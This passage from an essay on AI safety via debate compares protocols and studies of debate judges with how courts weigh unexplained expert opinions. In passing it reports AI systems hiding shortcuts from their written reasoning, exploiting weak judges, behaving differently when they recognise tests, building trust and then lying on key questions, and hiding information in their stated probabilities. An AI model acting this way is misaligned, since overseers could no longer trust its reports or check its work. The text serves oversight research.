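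Even when step-by-step reasons exist, they may be too long to give. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation can be short when each step only has to make sense to an AI, but too long for the AI ever to write out in steps a person could judge. An honest debater in that position may have nothing better to offer than its conclusion.

### Prover-estimator debate

The best-developed response to obfuscated arguments is prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2025. It gives the debaters different jobs. The prover answers the question and defends the answer, and the estimator only has to say how likely various claims are to be true. A debate runs as follows:

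1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks its answer into a few smaller claims that together would settle the question.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to those claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
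5. The debaters break that claim down in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

In every round but the last, the error is the difference between the estimator's probability for a claim and the probability implied by its estimates for the smaller claims. In the last round, it is the difference between the estimator's probability and the person's judgment. The prover gains points in proportion to the error if it predicted the direction correctly, and loses points if it didn't. The estimator's score is always the opposite of the prover's. The prover also earns a small reward at the start if the estimator's first probability favors the prover's answer.

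In earlier versions of debate, the opponent had to find the flaw. In this version, the prover has to find an error in the estimator's probabilities, so the estimator wins if neither of them can find one.

The large-number example shows why this helps. An honest estimator says that the number is certainly not prime. When the prover divides the candidates into ten ranges, the estimator answers that exactly one range contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. The claim "there is no factor here" therefore gets a probability of 90 percent for each range. Suppose the prover picks a range and says that 90 percent is too low. If someone could check the range, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 once. Its average gain would be zero, and it would do no better by saying that 90 percent is too high, so the estimator defeats the dishonest argument without finding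 the false claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy the prover adopts, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, tell from the truth. This estimator needs not much more computing power than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can beat any estimator if the prover knows the answer to every smaller claim and its argument is stable.

Stability limits how far small errors can add up. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, even if the errors fall in the most damaging pattern. For example, a debater might argue that a drug works because two thirds of the published studies found that it does. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a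 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 percent chance of being wrong. A proof with 100 necessary steps is much less stable. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is always wrong, each step has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong, but the proof always fails.

Because of this, the protocol rejects some true arguments. Suppose an honest prover offers a correct proof with 100 steps. A dishonest estimator can insist that the conclusion is false and give each step a 99 percent chance of being right, claiming that one unknown step must be wrong. The prover knows that every step is correct, but it gains almost nothing by challenging any one estimate, because each is off by only one percentage point. An honest estimator would give the same probabilities for a false proof whose mistake nobody could find. Since the probabilities are the same in both cases, the protocol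 rejects both proofs.

The debate's rules could make later rounds count for much more, so that even a one-point error carried a large penalty. But this would shrink the reward for giving the right answer at the start, and developers would need a huge number of debates to train on that reward.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that people judge individual claims imprecisely, so one should distrust a conclusion that depends very exactly on many such judgments. This argument is convincing for evidence from medicine or social science, but less so for mathematics and some engineering, where a long chain of reasoning can be sound because each step is reliable. They suggest that debaters could write mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, and keep prover-estimator debate for less exact claims. Nobody knows how many important questions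 have stable arguments that a prover could find.

The guarantees have other limits. The 2025 version had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, then joined as co-authors. The corrected guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also requires the prover to break each claim into only a few parts, because the computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with their number. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will find it, since the procedure in the proof requires the true answers in advance.

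The protocol makes some use of unexplained judgment. The estimator never has to justify its figure of 90 percent, because the rules score it. But the prover still has to break its answer into parts. If the answer is a learned impression of some code and can't be broken down, the debate goes straight to a person, who has no better way of judging it than before.

### What better rules can and cannot add

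Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. One debater breaks its claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. If the opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a smaller claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each claim matters to the conclusion, and the debate continues from there.

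Suppose a debater says that 66 of 99 papers support some statistical assumption, when most do not. At most 49 papers can support it, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false, and an opponent who picks one at random has about one chance in four of finding a false one. If the debater had said that 50 papers support the assumption, a single false claim could be enough to reverse the majority, and the opponent's chance might be only one in 50. Over five levels of debate with these odds at each level, the opponent would catch a lie about once in 1,000 debates in the first case and once in about 300 million in the second.

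Li and colleagues prove that their protocol works for each question, not just on average, and that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer human judgments on delicate arguments if it treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. A protocol that needs substantially fewer would have to draw on further knowledge of how people judge. Both results assume that the person's final judgment is correct. The opponent also needs a list of smaller claims to sample from, but a debater who doesn't explain a judgment does not supply one.

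In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think that an AI's advantage over people is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world that people have not. Most theorists of debate assume instead that an AI knows more because it can compute more. Lechner and colleagues therefore ask how debaters learn, and how many wrong answers they give while learning.

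Lechner and colleagues model debaters who face a series of questions without knowing exactly what standards the debate judge applies. After each debate, the debaters learn the verdict but never the true answer. The researchers define a quantity, the debate learning dimension, that equals the lowest limit on mistakes that debaters can guarantee if they work together and do not choose at random.

Opposing debaters can do much worse than cooperating ones. In one constructed example, opponents give the wrong answer half of the time in the worst case, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Part of the problem is how researchers score the opponent. A perfect proposer would win every debate, so if researchers rate opponents only by their worst possible result, an opponent that always gives way looks as good as any other. A proposer facing that opponent may never discover that its answer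 is wrong. Counting only the debates an opponent could have won fixes this problem, but opponents can still do worse than cooperating debaters in other cases. This is not yet a good reason to replace debate with cooperation, because the model is based on the assumption that cooperating debaters want to find the truth, and researchers turned to debate because they could not assume this.

Wrong verdicts can also cause disproportionately many mistakes. In ordinary machine learning of this kind, where the learner eventually sees the answers, *k* wrong answers in the feedback add roughly *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. In debate, *k* wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times the debate learning dimension. If that dimension is large, debaters could often be wrong even when the judge who trains them rarely is.

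Lechner and colleagues focus on learning, but they do not show how to check an unexplained judgment. Their model assumes that every correct answer has arguments that would convince a reliable debate judge whatever the opponent replies, so the debaters only have to learn which arguments those are.

### Getting at what a model has learned

Barnes and Filan also discussed imitative generalization, which could supplement debate. It grew out of Christiano's idea of "learning the prior." Researchers would try to put what the model has learned into a form that people can read and evaluate once, in advance, instead of checking a learned pattern each time a debater relies on it.

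They would search for a set of notes, *z*, about how to answer some type of question. Good notes have to seem plausible to people and also help people predict the answers in the training data. If each case in the data consists of a question *x* and its answer *y*, the search looks for the notes with the highest value of

log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The first term measures how plausible people find the notes before they see the data. The second adds up how strongly a person using the notes would have expected the right answer in each case. Since people cannot read millions of cases, models would learn to imitate both kinds of judgment. People would then use the best notes to answer new questions, and another model would learn to answer as they do.

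Suppose all the pneumonia X-rays in a training set came from one hospital, which leaves a metal marker in the corner of every image. A model might learn to look for the marker and then fail on patients from other hospitals. The notes "look for cloudy areas in the lungs" and "look for the marker" might fit the training data equally well, but people would find the first far more plausible, so the search would select it. A surprising rule could still be selected if it predicted the data much better, because the second term grows with every case.

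A debater could then cite a note instead of asking the debate judge to trust its experience, and researchers would already have measured how well that note fit the data. If the notes were too long for anyone to read in full, the debaters could argue over which ones applied.

It is hard to write notes that people can understand and that still contain everything the model has learned. A pattern that a network detects in an image may take a huge amount of text to describe. Researchers could include an annotated network in the notes, but the annotations might be wrong. For example, a part labeled "cloudy lungs" might actually respond to the marker. A later explanation, *notes on learning the prior*, treats the idea as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan.

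Some of the same researchers use "heuristic argument" in a technical sense that has little to do with learned hunches. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) use it for reasoning that estimates a mathematical quantity without proving its value. This reasoning treats two things as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. For example, if 30 percent of the numbers in a set have one property and 40 percent have another, the first estimate is that 12 percent have both. Showing that the properties tend to occur together would give a reason to raise the estimate.

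Christiano and colleagues leave open whether any formal procedure can accept all the sensible heuristic arguments of this type without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a further requirement, that such a procedure should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised the estimate. A heuristic argument falls short of proof, but unlike an unexplained judgment, it states its assumptions, so an opponent can attack them.

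### How debate judges respond

When debaters offer little that a debate judge can check, the verdict may depend on how they present their case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested how much presentation matters in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They had AI systems write debates about short detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic: jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or repeated appeals to an early impression. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a side.

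The tactics moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. That side would win about 59 percent of otherwise evenly balanced debates. Jargon alone had an estimated effect of 7.2 points, but no single tactic's effect was statistically significant. Only a fraction of the participants saw each tactic, so the study does not show that jargon is harmless. It also does not show that jargon makes an unexplained judgment more convincing, because both sides argued from evidence in the story.

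The average probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if the tactic changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models and changed no model's verdict in the opposite direction. They also told the debaters which tactics to use, so the study does not show that training would produce such tactics.

Only 30 percent of the participants correctly identified which side was using a tactic. Those who did chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Speaking order had a larger effect than the tactics. Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. They may have been more careful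 readers, but the result is consistent with debate working better when the debate judge has something concrete to check.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. It describes five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, argued both sides. In the main debate experiment, people's accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

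The gain is evidence for debate, but people started below the 50 percent accuracy expected from guessing and were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time afterward. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Discussion among the participants after the debate did not improve accuracy.

Results for AI models as debate judges were more mixed than the study's title suggests. When the models had no instructions about what to believe beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that drop could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. A judge's accuracy without debate is therefore a poor guide to whether debate will help it.

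Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments, in which debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the debate judge could not. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently do better than letting the debate judge answer alone. One likely reason is that debaters without a text have no particular passage to point to and must rely more on their general knowledge.

In most of these experiments the debaters were not trained to win, and training could make them better at exploiting a debate judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe a recent experiment in which training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit that judge. In another, models trained through debate were less prone to earn rewards by cheating than models trained with a standard method that uses AI feedback.

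## Applying the courts' questions to AI debaters

A trial judge who cannot follow an expert's reasoning can still identify the exact claim, ask for an explanation, consider whether experience could have taught the skill, look for test results, and limit what the jury hears. A debate judge, or the developers who write a debate's rules, could do the same with an AI debater's unexplained judgment. This is an extrapolation, since courts developed these steps for human witnesses. The nearest thing to official support is the work of the federal rule-makers, who have spent three years considering how courts should handle AI output, including output nobody can explain.

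### Proposed Rule 707

If an expert witness relies on an AI system, the trial judge screens that reliance under Rule 702. But a party may offer the output without an expert, such as through someone who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), Rule 702 does not clearly apply to such evidence. Jesse Furman, a federal trial judge in New York, chairs the committee, which drafts the evidence rules. In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to cover this evidence. The rule would require "machine-generated" evidence to meet Rule 702's requirements whenever the same opinion would have to meet them if it came from a human witness.

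The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, as its *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied, in effect, that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

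In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. Under the new draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge could accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances". Under the draft note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should in most cases find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The committee compared this to experience-based testimony and quoted its 2000 note, which requires a witness to explain how experience leads to the conclusion. It made an exception for a party that shows through an expert how the system was trained and proves, for example with validation studies, that its error rate is low.

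That exception is more lenient for machines than the 2000 note is for people. A human witness who relies on experience has to explain it, and the committee did not offer test results as a substitute. In 2024, Richard Sullivan, a judge on the committee, had seen the need for a different approach to machines. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* quotes him as saying that the lack of a witness who can explain how a machine learns "doesn't mean it's not reliable", but does put the machine beyond the usual *Daubert* analysis.

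The rule is not in force and may never take effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment and scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

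Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarizes an alternative proposed by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and Bellin would extend it to what an AI system told them. The committee had doubted that hearsay law fits, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. An AI debater can at least answer questions, but how much that helps depends on whether its answers reveal anything about its judgment.

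### Fixing the claim and asking for reasons

If a debater calls a new program "risky", nobody can score that statement, because no later event would show it to be wrong. The rules of the debate can require a more exact claim, such as "there is an 80 percent chance that this program will crash in its first month of use." Developers can set this requirement before the debate starts, whereas a trial judge has to extract a precise claim from lawyers who may prefer a vague one.

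Developers can also determine how narrowly to state the claim. The judge in Carlson's case could only guess whether heavy wear made a tire harder to read, but developers can test whether a program's length matters by comparing the debater's error rates on short and long programs.

But some questions don't allow an exact claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a way for people to check an AI's claims, limited to statements that are definitely true or false, such as "This program will crash within a month." A statement like "This research plan is wise" probably doesn't qualify, and on such questions a debater may have little to offer except intuition.

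Once the claim is fixed, the debate judge can ask the debater how its training supports the conclusion. Under the committee's 2000 note, a trial judge should ask the same about a witness's experience. A language model will answer fluently, but its answer may not describe how it reached the conclusion.

Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with an experiment similar to the one with the stockings. They showed language models sample questions whose right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions and justified the choice with reasons about the subject matter, hardly ever mentioning the pattern.

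Later models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, have the same fault to a lesser degree. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

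Training can make stated reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly, to the model's written reasoning. According to details from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

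This was one small run, separate from any released model, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end. But the result is a warning for debate, which rewards debaters for what they write. If a penalty can teach a model to leave out incriminating reasons, a reward for persuasion may teach it to give reasons only because they persuade. This is an inference, since Google's model was not debating.

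Developers can reduce the danger by basing rewards only on the argument a debater presents, not on its private reasoning. They can then have another model read that reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that this can be far more effective at catching shortcuts than watching a model's actions and outputs alone, and that GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini this way. Courts can't read a witness's thoughts, so debate judges have an advantage here. But the advantage is smallest when a debater's judgment is tacit, which is when a judge needs it most, because the private reasoning may contain nothing more than "this looks wrong".

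### Checking the claim without the explanation

In court, the other side can check the reasons a witness gives for an opinion, even if those reasons played no part in forming it. Zhang and colleagues build a method on a similar idea, which they call verifiability without transparency. A person decides whether to accept an AI's claim by checking relevant facts, without needing to know how the AI arrived at the claim.

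In each round, the person asks for a detail, the AI supplies it, and the person checks it. The person accepts the claim once the passed checks add up to a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if any check fails or the rounds run out first. A pass counts as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing that check, whatever the AI replied.

Suppose the AI claims to have multiplied two large matrices, which are tables of numbers. Zhang and colleagues mention a randomized test, Freivalds' check, that takes much less work than redoing the multiplication. A wrong product fails the check at least half the time, so it would pass five such checks at most 1 time in 32.

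Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a limit the person chooses, even if the AI adapts its answers to the questions. The proof requires a reliable bound on how often each check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake. The checks can also reject true claims. If the AI answers adequately and the person checks correctly in 95 percent of rounds, a true claim that has to pass ten rounds may be accepted only about 60 percent of the time.

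In simulations, one AI model challenged another's answers to difficult exam questions. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers left unrevised after the challenge were more accurate than the rest. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a person would carry out the checks.

A debate judge could test an unexplained judgment by checking its consequences. If a debater claims that a program is flawed, the judge can run the program on random inputs. If the program fails on one input in ten, thirty inputs have about a 96 percent chance of exposing the flaw, but they will almost never expose a flaw that affects one input in a million. A debater that could name an input on which the program fails would settle the matter, but it would no longer be relying on unexplained judgment.

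Zhang and colleagues distinguish their guarantee, which covers each false claim, from methods that control only the average error rate over cases like those in a test set. When an unexplained judgment has no consequences that anyone can check in time, the debate judge can hope only to limit the average error rate. The courts' remaining steps can show how often a debater is right, but not whether it is right in a particular case.

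### Whether training could have taught the skill

Kahneman and Klein argue that trustworthy intuition requires regular cues and practice with good feedback. A language model has had plenty of practice, since it may have read more code than any team of programmers, but the quality of its feedback needs closer inspection.

A model that learned by predicting the next words of existing programs got feedback about what programmers write, which is only loosely related to whether their programs work. If developers then ran programs and rewarded the model for spotting the ones that failed, it got feedback on whether programs work. If they instead trained it only on debate verdicts, it learned what convinces debate judges, and its position is like that of a handwriting examiner who treats a conviction as proof that she was right.

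Developers can look up how they trained a model, whereas a trial judge has to rely on a detective's memory of his career. Under the committee's draft note on Rule 707, courts would consider whether the training data represent the population in the case. A debater that learned from students' exercises might fail that test when it judges banking software.

A good answer would show only that the debater *could* have learned the skill. The imagined X-ray model had regular cues and perfect feedback, but it wrongly learned to rely on one hospital's metal marker.

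### Testing the debater

Developers can test a debater far more thoroughly than anyone has tested a human expert. They can give it 10,000 programs with the answers hidden, about 100 times as many cases as each examiner had in the FBI's fingerprint study. The debater also cannot drop out when the programs get difficult.

Developers can also test the actual "witness" instead of relying on an average for its profession. A saved copy of a debater has the same settings as the original, so the copy's test results also describe the debater that will argue the case, at least until developers update the model and have to test it again.

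They can also rerun a case with one detail changed, such as the programmer's name or the side the debater has to argue. If the judgment changes, something irrelevant has influenced it. A fresh copy of a model has no memory of the first run, whereas a human examiner may remember the case when a psychologist repeats it. The committee's draft note has a related item on whether others can reproduce or audit a system's output.

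A debater can attach a probability to each judgment, which lets developers check its calibration. A debater is calibrated if the claims it makes at 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time, and likewise at other levels of confidence. Luck would rarely move a calibrated debater's result by more than about 2.5 percentage points in a test of 1,000 claims made at 80 percent confidence, but could easily move it by 15 points in a test of 20. Few human experts have made enough claims with known outcomes for a court to check them this way.

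A debater can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell flawed programs from sound ones. If one program in ten is flawed, a debater achieves this by giving every program a 10 percent chance of being flawed. Developers therefore need a score that also rewards telling programs apart, such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a flaw, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. The debater that always answers 10 percent scores 0.09. A debater that gives 180 of 1,000 programs a 50 percent chance and the rest about 1 percent, and is calibrated on both groups, scores about 0.055.

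Training can also damage calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a set of exam questions before the final stages of training and much less so afterward. Rewarding a debater for winning may train it to express more confidence than it has, so developers should measure calibration after debate training, not before.

A court is better off in other respects. Developers can score a test only if they know the answers, but they want debate for questions whose answers they cannot check, so the test cases will tend to be smaller or easier than the questions that matter. A debater might be right about 95 percent of 200-line programs and do little better than chance on a system of two million lines. Under the draft note on Rule 707, courts would also consider whether anyone had validated the process in "circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand." Developers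 could record a debater's predictions about real software and score them a year later, though by then they may have replaced the model.

A debater may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose it recognizes three out of four tests and errs 2 percent of the time on those and 10 percent of the time otherwise. Its measured error rate would be 4 percent, but its error rate in real use would be 10 percent. Developers can try to hide the tests among real questions, as a crime laboratory can hide its tests in casework.

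AI companies take the possibility seriously. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes tests in which an automated rater judges how often a model was aware that it was in an evaluation. A low count is less reassuring because the experiments with hints suggest that models often don't mention what they notice.

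Debaters also have no outside profession to set a standard of rigor, as tire engineering did for Carlson. A debater's only ordinary practice is what its developers arrange, and agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence of rigor because the copies share its mistakes. Human programmers could set a standard for small programs, but not for work they can no longer follow. The committee's draft note suggests, as a partial substitute, evaluation by people who have real access to the system and are independent of its developer.

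### When a good record misleads

Suppose developers test a debater on 100 flawed programs and 100 sound ones. It flags 90 of the flawed programs and 10 of the sound ones, but cannot explain why it flagged them. In real use, one program in ten is flawed. Out of 1,000 programs, the debater would flag 90 of the 100 flawed ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones. A flag therefore raises the chance of a flaw from 10 percent to 50 percent, which makes it strong evidence even though the debater has given no reasons.

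The calculation assumes that the debater's record applies to the program in dispute, which may not be true if the debater chooses when to rely on intuition. Suppose it can point to specific code in 800 of the programs and judges the other 200, perhaps the hardest, by intuition alone. On those 200, its false flags rise to 45 percent, but it still detects 90 percent of the flaws, and one program in ten is still flawed.

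| Programs | Flawed programs flagged | Sound programs flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| The 800 it judges from specific code | 72 of 80 | 9 of 720 | 89% |
| The 200 it judges by intuition | 18 of 20 | 81 of 180 | 18% |

A debate judge who knew only the overall record would think an intuitive flag was right half the time, but it is wrong more than four times in five. Risinger warned trial judges against the same mistake.

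The numbers are invented, but debates could easily produce this kind of selection. A debater that has found a bug will normally show it, so the unexplained flags will come mostly from cases where it found nothing to show. If every flag gets credit because of the debater's good overall record, a debater trained to win can gain by flagging a program whenever it has no better argument.

Developers can correct for this by scoring intuitive flags separately. They also have to let the debater choose when to rely on intuition, with the same rewards as in a real debate. If they make it judge every test program by intuition, they will measure how good its intuition is in general rather than in the cases where the debater would use it.

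### Giving no credit or credit by track record

Developers could tell the debate judge to give no credit to debaters' unexplained judgments. A debater could then never win by assertion, and nobody would need a large set of test cases. Debaters would also have a reason to look for evidence that the debate judge can check.

The rule discards useful information. Suppose engineors have time to inspect 180 of the 1,000 programs. If they choose at random, they will find about 18 flaws, but if they inspect the ones the debater flagged, they will find 90. Even the intuitive flags in the table help. Inspecting the 99 flagged programs out of the 200 would uncover 18 of the 20 flaws, compared with about 10 if the engineers chose 99 at random.

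A no-credit rule may also encourage invented reasons. A debater that is right but cannot explain why will lose unless it gives a persuasive reason anyway. Google's training run suggests that pressure on stated reasoning can make that reasoning less honest.

The rule errs on the side of caution when a debater says "trust me, this program is safe", because ignoring the claim leaves the program unapproved. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also appeal to caution to defend prover-estimator debate's rejection of some correct arguments. But if the program will go into use unless someone objects successfully, ignoring a debater's correct warning that "something is wrong here" lets the flaw through.

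Under a track-record rule, the debate judge gives an unexplained judgment as much weight as the debater's results on similar cases support. This keeps the information that the no-credit rule discards. But developers have to pay for test cases of every relevant kind and repeat the tests when the model changes. The weights will also be wrong if the tests differ too much from the real questions.

A debater could also earn trust and then abuse it. If it answers 990 ordinary questions correctly and lies about the ten most important, its record is still 99 percent accurate when every question counts equally. A human witness could do this too, but would have to plan it over a career, whereas training might produce this behavior in an AI debater without anyone intending it.

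*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) proposes something that resembles a track-record rule. It would give less weight to debaters that persistently depart from human judgment, and a cross-examining debater would look for such departures over a moving window of rounds. This creates more work for whoever verifies the debate. Because the proposal targets persistent bias, it would presumably miss a single well-timed lie.

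Holland and colleagues were concerned with a different weakness, which a record of correct answers would not reveal. In their mathematical model, a debater reports probabilities and can adjust each one slightly without reducing its chance of winning. It can use these adjustments to convey information unrelated to the question, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. More generally, they point out that a debater can influence what the debate judge believes about other matters by choosing which true claims to present and in what order.

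Developers can combine the two rules by using an unexplained flag to decide where people look, but not who wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe code reviewers who work roughly this way. Reviewers often cannot find a bug by reading the code, but they can estimate from its structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. Similarly, the surgeon's impression of failing knees in *Sprafka* should have been treated as a reason to investigate, but not as a basis for deciding the case.

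How good a record the debater needs depends on what its flag will be used for, much as Denbeaux and Risinger argued that the necessary reliability depends on the legal purpose. Suppose an undetected flaw costs a company $20,000 and an inspection that would find it costs $3,000. The inspection is worth the money if the chance of a flaw is above 15 percent. The chance is well below that for an unflagged program from the difficult 200, but it is 18 percent for a program with an intuitive flag, which is enough to justify an inspection. If abandoning the program would cost $12,000, the chance of a flaw would have to exceed 60 percent to justify abandoning it without an inspection, so even a flag that indicates a 50 percent chance would not be enough.

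If no inspection could settle a question, the debate judge must either ignore the flag or rely on the debater's record. Developers will also find it hardest to assemble test cases with known answers for such questions.
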